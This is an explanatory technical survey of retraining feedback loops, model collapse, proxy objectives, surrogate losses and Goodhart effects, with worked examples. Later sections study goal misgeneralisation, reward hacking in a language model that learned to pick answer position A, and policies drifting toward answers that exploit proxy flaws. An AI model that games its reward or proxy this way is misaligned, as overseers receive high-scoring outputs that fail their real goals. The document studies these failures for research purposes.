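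In this example, β and γ are both 1, and the performatively stable point becomes the worst model once ε exceeds γ/(2β), or 0.5. Retraining still converges to this point until ε reaches 1, so convergence doesn't show that the result is good. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex when ε is below γ/(2β), for a class of distribution maps that includes the coin's. They suggest estimating how the data respond to the model, then minimising the performative risk directly. For the coin, μ and ε can be calculated from the slopes observed after deploying two different models, and they give the optimum of 0.333.

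### Regularisation as a control on feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows feedback of any strength but assumes that part of the target doesn't depend on the model. For example, the time people spend watching a video may depend partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which in turn depends on the predicted watch time. Hardt assumes that after a model f is deployed, the average target at input x is

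αf*(x) + bf(x),

where f* is the model-independent signal, α is its strength and b is the strength of the feedback. The learner minimises squared error plus a penalty of δf(x)². At each input, the best prediction is the average target divided by 1 + δ, so retraining follows the affine recursion

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + bfₜ)/(1 + δ).

The fixed point of retraining is αf*/(1 + δ − b), and each round multiplies the model's difference from it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting model exactly when |b| is less than 1 + δ. A large enough penalty δ makes retraining converge to a multiple of f*, however strong the feedback is.

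Suppose video A has quality 1 and video B has quality 2, with α = 1 and b = 3. The platform starts with a predicted watch time of 4 for A and 0 for B.

| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 5 | B, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 2.17 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 121 | 26 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 364 | 80 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Limit | – | – | 0.33 | 0.67 |

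With the penalty, the better video overtakes the worse one in the fourth round. Otherwise, the worse video stays ahead and the predictions grow without limit.

In the limit, the actual watch times are 2 and 4, six times the predictions, so only the ranking is right. The performatively stable point of the original loss is instead αf*/(1 − b), which here means watch times of −0.5 and −1, in the wrong order. The penalty replaces this equilibrium with another. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can eliminate meaningful equilibria, but the one eliminated here makes no sense as a prediction, because watch time can't be negative.

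Hardt points out that an engineer doesn't have to wait for convergence. A's prediction changes by −1.83 in the first round and −0.92 in the second, so the ratio of the second change to the first, b/(1 + δ), is 0.5 and b is 3. Substituting b into the recursion gives αf*.

If the platform needs only a ranking, it can rescale the predictions to a fixed size before each deployment instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that the direction of the predictions then converges to that of f* for any positive b, unless they start out pointing in exactly the opposite direction. Each round divides the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and f* by at least (α + b)/b. If display accounts for 90% of the response and quality for 10%, the guaranteed reduction is only about 10% per round.

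The recursion holds only if the model is well specified and the set of possible inputs stays the same. The target can respond nonlinearly to the deployed prediction, since a logistic model follows the same recursion if the log-odds of the outcome are affine in that prediction.

The conclusion about rankings also requires b to be the same for every input. Hardt shows that when b varies, the limit at x is αf*(x)/(1 + δ − b(x)), which may not be proportional to f*. If b is 5 for video A and 0 for video B, then with δ = 5 the predictions converge to 1 for A and 0.33 for B. A, the worse video, stays on top because its audience responds more to promotion. Even when b is constant, f* is only the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model, and that part could reflect a misleading title as easily as quality.

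### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo drop all restrictions on the distribution map by letting the learner deploy a mixture of several models. Each person receives a prediction from one randomly chosen model and responds to it. The mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data.

They obtain such mixtures from no-regret algorithms, which choose a model in each round and, over time, have an average loss almost as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This guarantee holds even when each round's data depend on the model just chosen, as they do under performative feedback. An equal-weight mixture of all the models deployed so far is therefore nearly performatively stable, with a gap of at most the average regret per round.

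In the threshold example, retraining on only the latest data made the model alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the learner instead starts from θ = 0 and retrains on all past data, the next models are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, ³⁄₇ and so on, approaching ½. About half of the pooled outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so ½ is also the best single prediction for them. The mixture of deployed models is therefore nearly performatively stable, although deploying ½ alone would make every outcome 0.

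For convex losses without curvature, the guaranteed gap shrinks as 1/√T after T deployments, so a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many deployments. Deployment is often the bottleneck. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, describe a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method repeatedly shrinks the region of parameters left to search, and it needs about d · log(1/gap) deployments for a model with d parameters, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

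They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the gap has to be smaller than 1/d. For a model with millions of parameters, this is still far too many deployments. If a larger gap is acceptable, the slower no-regret methods can be the better choice, because the number of deployments they need doesn't have to grow with d.

Farina and Perdomo also show when one model can replace the mixture. If ρ is at most 1 and the parameters stay in a bounded range, averaging the parameters in the mixture their method finds gives an approximately performatively stable model. This fails in the threshold example because the average is close to ½, where the distribution map jumps.

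### Language models trained on their own text

Text written by language models ends up in the training data of later models. Training on more and more of this text can make models worse, which is called *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if each round of training includes too little fresh real data.

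Hardt applies the affine recursion to this case. Let P* be the distribution of the next word in human text and Pₜ the current model's distribution. If a share λ of the new training data comes from the current model and the rest is fresh human text, then with unlimited data the next model is

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ.

The gap between the model and human text is multiplied by λ each round. With 10% fresh text (λ = 0.9), it falls to 1% of its original size in 44 rounds. The gap still goes to zero if the share of fresh text shrinks over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite.

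Developers may instead keep all the old data and add to them. If 10% of each addition is fresh human text, Hardt's formula implies that the gap shrinks only as t^(−0.1) after t rounds, because the old data, including text from early models, keep their influence. Halving the gap therefore takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

If λ is 1, the recursion leaves the model unchanged, so every model is performatively stable. In practice, training on generated text alone makes the model worse, because each sample is finite. A word with probability 0.001 is missing from about 37% of samples of 1,000 words. A model that exactly matched the frequencies in one of those samples would never produce the word again.

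Fresh text can bring the word back, but a small share leaves considerable error. Each round's sampling error carries over to the next, multiplied by λ, so the variance of a word's estimated frequency settles at about 1/(1 − λ²) times that of a single sample. The typical error is then 2.3 times that of a single sample if 10% of the text is fresh, and 7 times if 1% is. This may help explain why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calls small, fixed proportions of real data insufficient, while Hardt's recursion converges with any fixed proportion above zero. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists theoretical results, for models from linear regression to softmax classifiers, in which mixing in real data reduces collapse.

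### When people choose which outputs to keep

The affine recursion treats generated text as a random sample of the model's output. In practice, people repost or save the outputs they like, and these are more likely to become training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this selection. Users choose one of several outputs, each with probability proportional to exp(s·r), where r is how much they like the output and s is how strongly r affects their choice. With many outputs to choose from, selection multiplies each output's probability by exp(s·r) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

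This is the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength 1/s, with the previous model as the reference policy. Therefore, if preferences stay fixed and there are no fresh data, ten rounds of selection have the same effect as one optimisation with a tenth of the penalty.

Suppose a model produces two kinds of output, equally common at first, and selection doubles the odds of the first kind each round. With no fresh data, the first kind makes up 99.9% of the output after ten rounds. If half of each training set is fresh data in which the two kinds are equally common, the first kind's share settles at 64%, and with 10% fresh data it settles at about 90%. The affine recursion predicts 50% in both cases.

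Wei and colleagues also let users' preferences drift towards what the model shows them. Without fresh data, any output with a large enough initial advantage can then take over completely, so the result depends on the starting point. In an experiment with an image generator, when the initial users preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they preferred cats, cats took over instead. With 90% real images in each training set, all ten classes stayed about equally common in both cases.

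Wei and colleagues prove that enough fresh data leads to the same equilibrium from every starting point. But for the value of s used in the experiment, their condition allows generated images to make up only about one part in ten billion of the training data. The experiment used 10%, so the theorem doesn't explain why the experiment worked.

The choice of fresh data also affected the result. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four expensive-to-collect classes to make up at least 8% of the output. When half of each training set was fresh data spread evenly over all ten classes, the four classes' shares were 5.9% to 7.7%. When only a third was fresh but the mix was chosen to protect those four classes, their shares were 8.4% to 11.3%, at about the same collection cost.

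## If the proxy optimum is stable, is the true objective safe?

A stable proxy optimum does not make the true objective safe. The proxy optimum moves only a little when the data shift a little, but the optimum of the true objective can move much further, or in the opposite direction. Retraining on the proxy can then increase the true loss while lowering the proxy loss. To rule this out, the designers have to know something about the true objective, such as how far its optimum can move.

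### One proxy, two possible true targets

In the running example, the proxy target is x² and the model is a line through the origin. Suppose the true target is either (7/3)x² − x or x − x²/3. For any target cx² + dx and inputs uniform on [0, a], the best slope is 3ac/4 + d. The best slope is therefore 7a/4 − 1 for the first true target, 1 − a/4 for the second, and 3a/4 for the proxy. At a = 1 all three are 0.75, so a line trained on the proxy is also the best line for either true target.

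On [0, 2], the proxy optimum is 1.5. The next table gives the excess true loss, which is a line's loss on the true target minus the loss of the best line for that target.

| True target | True optimum on [0, 2] | Excess if the slope stays at 0.75 | Excess after retraining on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7/3)x² − x | 2.5 | 2.04 | 0.67 |
| x − x²/3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

Retraining removes two-thirds of the excess in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. The proxy data are identical in both cases, so the engineer can't tell from them which case applies.

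The true target minus the proxy target is (4/3)x² − x in the first case and the negative of that in the second. The two optima differ by the average of x times this difference, divided by E[x²]. On [0, 1] that average is zero, because the contributions from small and large inputs cancel. On [0, 2] the contributions from large inputs outweigh those from small inputs, and the optima differ by 1.

A few true targets from the new range would settle the question. With 100, the engineer could estimate the difference of 1 with a standard error of about 0.14. On the old range, the same calculation would give zero on average in both cases, however many true targets the engineer collected. The engineer would have to compare the two targets input by input to see that they differ there.

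### The gap inequality

Write θ*(P) for the optimum of the true objective under P, and let K and K* be the stability constants of the proxy optimum and the true optimum. To get from θ(Q) to θ*(Q), we can go back to the old proxy optimum, across to the old true optimum, and forward to the new true optimum. By the triangle inequality,

‖θ(Q) − θ*(Q)‖ ≤ ‖θ(P) − θ*(P)‖ + (K + K*) · W1(P, Q).

The gap after the shift is therefore at most the old gap plus the size of the shift times the sum of the two constants. When the β/γ bound applies to both losses, each constant is that loss's own β/γ.

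In the example, W1 is 0.5, K is 1.5, and K* is 3.5 for the first true target and 0.5 for the second. For the first target, the proxy and true optima move in the same direction, the true one further, and the bound is 2.5. For the second, they move in opposite directions, and the bound is 1, which equals the actual gap.

Making the proxy more stable doesn't remove the K* term. If the proxy target were the straight line 0.75x, K would be zero, but the gap to the first true optimum on [0, 2] would be 1.75 instead of 1.

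If the true optimum can jump, no finite K* exists and a small shift can produce a large gap. W1 also has to include changes in the true target. If users start to want something different but annotators keep following the same instructions, the true optimum moves even though the proxy data stay the same.

### First-order and second-order losses

If the proxy optimum starts at an interior optimum of the true objective, a small shift raises the true loss only slightly, because the excess loss grows with the square of the distance between the two optima. If the optima already differ, the gradient of the true loss at the proxy optimum isn't zero, and the true loss changes in proportion to the shift.

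Changing the first true target to (7/3)x² − x/2 raises its optimum by 0.5 on every range, so the gap starts at 0.5 instead of 0. In the next table, the engineer retrains on the proxy each time the range widens.

| Range of inputs | Excess true loss, no initial gap | Excess true loss, initial gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0 | 0.0417 |
| [0, 1.05] | 0.0005 | 0.0556 |
| [0, 1.1] | 0.0020 | 0.0726 |

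Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the loss in the middle column but only about doubles the increase in the last column. The increase at [0, 1.1] is about 0.031, fifteen times the loss without an initial gap.

A first-order change can also be an improvement. On the new data, a small move of the parameters lowers the true risk if it points against the gradient of that risk, and raises it if it points along the gradient. The size of the move doesn't determine which happens, so a bound on displacement limits how much the true risk can rise but doesn't show whether it rises.

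If the true optimum lies on a boundary, the cost can be first order even with no initial gap.

### Calibrated surrogate losses

In classification, where the true objective is to minimise the error rate, there is a theory of when minimising a surrogate such as the hinge loss achieves this. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2018) extends the theory's main result, which Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006.

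Let the label be 1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of a score f(x). At an input where the label is 1 with probability η, let H(η) be the lowest expected surrogate loss among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign, minus the lowest among all scores. The surrogate is calibrated if H(η) is positive for every η other than ½, which means that choosing the wrong sign always raises the lowest expected surrogate loss a score can reach.

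For a calibrated surrogate, there is an increasing function ψ with ψ(0) = 0 such that

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate risk

for every scoring function and every data distribution. Both excesses are measured against the best of all possible functions. For the hinge loss, H(η) = |2η − 1| and ψ(t) = t, so an excess hinge risk of 0.01 means an excess error rate of at most 0.01. For the squared loss (1 − yf(x))², ψ(t) = t², and the same excess risk allows an excess error rate of up to 0.1.

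This guarantee still holds under many covariate shifts. The best sign at each input depends only on η at that input, and a covariate shift leaves η unchanged. If no input becomes more than C times as common, the excess surrogate risk grows by at most a factor of C, because each input's contribution to it is zero or positive. For example, if the excess hinge risk is 0.01 on the old data, the excess error rate on the new data is at most 0.01C.

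Calibration can't help in a region without training data. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) gives an example in which the test inputs fill four squares but the training inputs fill only the two on the left. In one version, the labels on the right follow the same rule as on the left, and in the other they are reversed. A calibrated loss fitted to the left-hand squares has the same minimisers in both versions.

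### Why a restricted model can lose the guarantee

The theorem compares the model with the best of all functions. A model that can't represent that function may have to accept errors at some inputs to avoid errors at others, and the surrogate can weight those errors differently than the error rate does.

Suppose the score is θx, every example at x = 1 has label 1, and every example at x = 4 has label −1. A positive θ is right at 1 and wrong at 4, while a negative θ does the reverse. If a share s of the examples is at 4, a positive θ has the lower error rate as long as s is below one half. The squared loss has its minimum at

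θ = E[xy]/E[x²] = (1 − 5s)/(1 + 15s),

which turns negative once s exceeds 20%, because an error at x = 4 weighs more.

| Share at x = 4 | Fitted θ | Error rate of the fit | Lowest error rate with this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.200 | 10% | 10% |
| 19.9% | 0.0013 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| 20.1% | −0.0012 | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| 25% | −0.053 | 75% | 25% |

Between the middle rows, W1 is 0.006 and θ moves by 0.0025. The proxy optimum is stable, and the best sign for the true objective hasn't changed, yet the error rate quadruples. The optimal θ also switches sign at 20% under other calibrated losses, including the hinge and logistic losses. A function free to take any value at each input would be positive at 1 and negative at 4, so it would make no errors for any s.

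*Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes that the classical guarantee doesn't cover learning restricted to linear models or neural networks. H-consistency bounds, where H is the set of available models, are meant to cover these cases. They relate the excess true loss to the excess surrogate loss within H, after correcting both for what H can't represent. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives such bounds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer, among others.

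For reward models and direct preference optimisation, *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that no useful H-consistency bound can hold for every distribution. The true objective is to rank two responses correctly, and the surrogate is a loss on the difference between their scores. The paper assumes that for some pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms, every available model gives almost equal scores. If all the data come from one such pair, a model can rank it the wrong way round and still have almost the lowest attainable surrogate loss. With the logistic loss, for example, the loss is 0.6936 when the wrong response scores 0.001 higher and 0.6926 when the right response does.

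Misranking near-synonyms often does little harm, so the theorem is most worrying when a small difference in wording changes the meaning, as when one response contains an extra "not". Mohri and Zhong restore a guarantee by requiring the better response to lead by a margin. A fixed margin would force the model to favor one of two equivalent responses, so they scale the margin by how much the responses differ in meaning. In their experiments, the resulting model's responses won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons.

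### Short-term outcomes as a proxy

Direct evidence requires data that include the true outcome. Bansak and colleagues had such data for asylum seekers in the Netherlands. The true outcome was the share of time a person worked in the first two years after being assigned to a region, and the proxy was the same share for the first year. Two-year outcomes take a year longer to observe, so the engineer has to choose between older data on the true outcome and newer data on the proxy.

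Under the random-shift model, the most recent shift adds the same error whether we train on the true outcome or the proxy. Training on the true outcome also adds κ times the noise in that outcome, where κ is the strength of the earlier shift. Training on the proxy instead adds the squared average difference between the proxy and the true outcome for people with the same characteristics, plus κ times the noise in that difference. For example, if the noise in the outcome is 1, the noise in the difference is 0.4 and the squared average difference is 0.03, the proxy is better once κ exceeds 0.03/(1 − 0.4) = 0.05.

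A hybrid method learns from the older data how to predict the two-year outcome from the one-year outcome and a person's characteristics. It then fills in two-year outcomes for more recent arrivals and trains on those. Bansak and colleagues also weakened the proxy by shuffling half of the one-year outcomes, and strengthened the shift by shuffling the characteristics of half of the older records. The next table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

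| Data | True outcome, older data | Proxy, newer data | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 10.1 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Weaker proxy | 10.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Stronger shift | 12.6 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Both changes | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

Using the proxy worked better than using the true outcome on the recorded data, but it lost this advantage when the proxy's relation to the true outcome weakened. The comparison is imperfect because each person lived in only one region, so Bansak and colleagues estimated outcomes in every other region with a model fitted to all the data, including the test group's later outcomes.

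The hybrid was best in every row, and they prove that it is never worse than the alternatives if shifts average out to zero and the true outcome's relation to the proxy and the characteristics doesn't change. They warn that a temporary disruption breaks the first condition. For example, if the most recent data come from a pandemic year and conditions then return to normal, the older data may be the better guide. The hybrid also needs past records of the true outcome, so it can't be used when that outcome is never observed.

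### Goal misgeneralisation

A model can also pursue the wrong objective when its training reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, going to the corner earns almost as much as going to the cheese. The paper calls "go to the corner" a proxy goal, although the training reward is for reaching the cheese.

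The two goals differ in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Suppose these mazes make up a share α of training, rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops at some policy within ε of the best average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, that policy can pursue the proxy goal in every maze, because doing so loses at most α in average reward. If deployment then consists mostly of mazes where the goals differ, the same policy can lose nearly all the available reward. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which near-optimal policy training finds.

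In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the mazes where the policy has the highest regret, and the policy trains on those. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward in a maze and the best reward any policy could get there. If separating mazes are 1% of the original distribution, ignoring the cheese adds at most 0.01 to the average regret, but an adversary that picks only separating mazes can raise that a hundredfold. Picking the mazes with the lowest reward wouldn't work as well, because the adversary could choose mazes where no policy can earn much.

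If the adversary is perfect and the policy can observe the whole maze, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best average reward on every distribution of mazes. Real adversaries find separating mazes less reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three environments, with α from 0.001% to 10%.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Needed α of about 10% in two environments and 1% in the third |
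| Minimax regret, cheese in the corner | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower values |
| Minimax regret, strongest adversary with exact regret | Worked in all three environments at every positive α |
| Minimax regret, same adversary with estimated regret | Did worse than ordinary training in one environment |

Estimated regret failed in the environment where the agent collects keys and opens chests. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the separating levels, so the estimate of the best possible reward was too low. When α was zero, the adversary could succeed only if it could create separating levels by editing other levels.

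Minimax-regret training assumes that the reward is correct in the situations that distinguish the correct objective from a wrong one. If developers replaced that reward with a proxy that also rewarded reaching the corner, the training would make the agent pursue the proxy more reliably in unusual mazes. The method therefore helps when the training data rarely include such situations, but not when the objective itself is wrong.

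The same failure occurs in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on questions whose correct answer is always in position A. Every label was right, but the model learned to choose position A. Further training on unbiased data reversed the change, though unevenly.

The goal an agent learns can depend on its earlier training as well as on the latest data. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some in one stage and most in two, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often for about 90% of pairs left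 out of the fit. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage didn't reward. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences. An optimum map takes only the current distribution as input, so it can't represent this dependence on earlier training.

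### Training for the worst case

To prepare for a shift, distributionally robust training minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of P, rather than the average loss on P. If the new data's distribution is within that distance, its average loss can't exceed this worst-case average, apart from sampling error.

The guarantee applies only to the loss the engineer used. Suppose the engineer in the running example wants a line that does well on both [0, 1] and [0, 2]. The slope 1.5 has a proxy loss of 0.1 on both ranges, and no slope does better on the wider one, so 1.5 is the robust choice. If the true target is x − x²/3, the robust line has an excess true loss of 0.09 on the old range and 0.67 on the new one, while the ordinary slope of 0.75 has an excess true loss of 0 on the old range and 0.04 on the new one.

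The guarantee also depends on which distance is used. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would be infinite if data from [0, 1] shifted to include inputs beyond 1, so the guarantee wouldn't cover that shift. The worst allowed distribution weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/λ), where λ depends on the permitted distance. With λ = 1, an example with a loss of 5 gets about 148 times the weight of one with zero loss, so a few mislabelled examples can dominate training.

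Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each example's loss by an estimate of how closely its responses resemble a trusted distribution. On a dataset of human preferences, this raised the win rate of direct preference optimisation from 72.9% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.8% to 75.4% for Mistral-7B, though an existing method designed for mislabelled pairs reached 77.8% with Mistral. The trusted distribution came from the responses that annotators preferred, so the method corrects for unrepresentative responses but not for errors in the annotators' judgement.

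Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, point to evidence that robust training methods often perform notably worse in real-world settings. Their method leaves the model fixed and calculates the smallest change to the data that would raise the model's average loss to a chosen level. The change can move data points, reweight them or do both, and the engineer sets how heavily each is penalized.

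The result again depends on having the right loss. In the running example, stretching the inputs from [0, 1] to [0, 1.54] raises the proxy loss at slope 0.75 to 0.1. On the same range, the true loss at that slope is about 0.54 for the first true target and 0.011 for the second. An engineer who treated a proxy loss of 0.1 as the danger level would react far too late for the first target and needlessly for the second.

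Even tests for harmful shifts can rely on an unsound proxy. One kind trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new, unlabelled data. The disagreement the critic reaches helps bound the deployed model's error. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that two losses used to train such critics can fail to find the greatest disagreement, even if the critic can be any function. A test that misses some disagreement can make a harmful shift look safe. The paper's replacement loss found more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases tested.

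### Training on many proxies

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single proxy with a large family of requirements. In their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, each requirement consists of a loss, a data distribution and a threshold for an acceptable average loss. The framework aims to minimise the probability that a model violates a randomly drawn requirement. A driving model can't make up for hitting obstacles by imitating routine steering more closely, because it gets no further credit once it meets the imitation threshold. A requirement about hazards has its own data, so it can count heavily even if hazards are rare on ordinary roads.

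Developers can then test a finished model on requirements not used in its training. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the developers want to detect violations of more than 0.1. They can draw 120 fresh requirements, test the model on 35 examples for each, and accept it only if it meets every threshold. By one of the theorems, a model that violates more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test takes 4,200 examples, regardless of the model's size.

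It takes more data to measure how much worse the model does on the whole family of requirements than on the ones it was trained on. Estimating this gap to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² fresh requirements and as many examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

The paper also gives a training method, proxy-boosting, which repeatedly trains a model on a weighted mixture of the proxies and then gives more weight to those the model violates. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time it is used. On average over this choice, it meets every training requirement if some single model meets them all by some margin and each round of training comes close to the best possible result for its weights. With 100 proxies, a remaining margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem gives about 24,000 rounds as sufficient.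 Each round trains a model, so this would be impractical for large networks unless far fewer rounds were enough.

We don't yet know how many proxies a learner must train on before it also meets unseen ones. The certificate also depends on the distribution of requirements. If a learner violates up to 5% of requirements and 10% of the probability then moves to new ones, the share it violates can rise to 15%.

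Adding proxies helps only if they don't all miss the same errors. Suppose every requirement in the running example measured error against x², each on a different range of inputs. A model that fitted x² perfectly would pass them all but could still be wrong about either true target. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but they warn that the agent may share blind spots with the model it helps train.

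## When does stronger optimisation of the proxy turn against the true objective?

Stronger optimisation lowers true value once proxy score and true value are negatively correlated among the policy's current outputs. In earlier sections, the data shifted and the learner moved to the proxy's new optimum. Here the proxy stays fixed, and developers push a policy harder towards the proxy's maximum. This shifts the policy's outputs into regions where the proxy had little training data. Wang and colleagues describe how superficial features then dominate the score.

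### Tilting outputs towards a high score

Let π₀(y) be the probability of output y under a reference policy, r(y) its proxy score and v(y) its true value. Optimising with pressure λ gives the optimum under a KL penalty of strength τ = 1/λ, which is proportional to π₀(y)exp(λr(y)). The covariance formula for KL-penalised policies also applies when λ rises: the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with r. Therefore

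dE[v]/dλ = Cov(v, r) and dE[r]/dλ = Var(r).

More optimisation pressure never lowers the average proxy score, because the score's rate of change is a variance, which is never negative. The average true value rises only while its covariance with the proxy score is positive. These quantities are all computed over the current policy's outputs, so a strong correlation under the reference policy guarantees an improvement only at the start.

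In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) states the same identity for tilted inputs. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) interprets reinforcement learning from human feedback as this kind of tilt and shows that it can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward.

Suppose a reference policy gives poor answers 50% of the time, good answers 49.9% of the time, and answers that exploit a flaw in the proxy 0.1% of the time. Their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their true values are 0, 1 and 0.

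| Pressure λ | Share of exploiting answers | Average proxy score | Average true value | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.991 | 0.917 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 1.223 | 0.767 | −0.171 |
| 7 | 68.7% | 1.687 | 0.313 | −0.215 |

As λ increases, good answers first replace poor ones, but answers that exploit the proxy then replace the good ones. True value peaks at λ ≈ 3.11 and falls below its starting level once λ exceeds about 6.21.

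Under the reference policy, the correlation between proxy score and true value is 0.99. A test on 1,000 of its answers would include about one exploiting answer, so it would hardly reveal where true value peaks. If exploiting answers were a hundred times rarer, the peak would be at λ ≈ 5.41 instead. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't locate the turning point in advance without a mathematical description of how the proxy differs from their intent. In this example, however, developers could notice the turning point soon after reaching it. At λ = 5, a random sample of 20 answers from the optimised policy would contain four or five exploiting ones, which a judge of true value could recognise.

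Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove an extreme version of this result for states of the world that vary continuously. Suppose developers accept a proxy if it rarely differs from true value by more than a small tolerance on randomly sampled states. However strict the test, some proxy passes it but has its maximum at the worst possible state. They construct such a proxy by adding a spike to the true value function at that state, so narrow that random sampling almost always misses it. They stress that although such proxies exist, training may be unlikely to produce them.

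Some imperfect proxies never turn harmful. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that differs from the true reward only by a constant ranks every output correctly. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and others of methods that optimise outputs after training. In that analysis, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

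### Attributes missing from the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave out part of what people want. In its model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lower bound. True utility increases with every attribute, while proxy utility increases with the attributes it includes and doesn't depend on the others. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is continuous and increases with each attribute.

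Their first theorem is that if optimisation of the proxy converges to a state s*, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction. If some omitted attribute were above its bound at s*, lowering it slightly would reduce the cost without changing proxy utility, which would leave room to raise an included attribute. The new state would be feasible and have higher proxy utility than s*, but optimisation converges only to a state with the highest feasible proxy utility.

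The proxy optimum therefore lies on the boundary even when the true optimum is well above every lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

With lower bounds of zero, the true optimum sets every attribute to 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, its optimum sets each of those to √50 ≈ 7.07 and the other two to zero, for a true utility of about 14.1. In general, a proxy that adds up k of the four attributes gives a true utility of 10√k, so leaving out one attribute lowers utility to about 17.3.

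Optimising the proxy may raise true utility before lowering it. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 2, and diversity and well-being at about 6.78. It then moves resources from the second pair to the first, keeping the attributes within each pair equal. True utility rises from 17.6 to 20, then falls to 14.1, while the proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

### How bad does it have to get?

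The second theorem, on unlimited losses, uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Compactness requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states with cost at most 0 and utility at least u is closed and bounded, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes. Roughly, going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than u. The theorem is that Compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy brings true utility down to any chosen level, provided the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

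Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to explain actual harm, because the lower bounds may not be low enough. Suppose that x and y must be at least zero and satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. The proxy optimum has y = 0 and 2ˣ = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25. Optimising the proxy from (3, 3) lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25, while optimising it from (2, 2) raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but optimisation is harmful only in the first.

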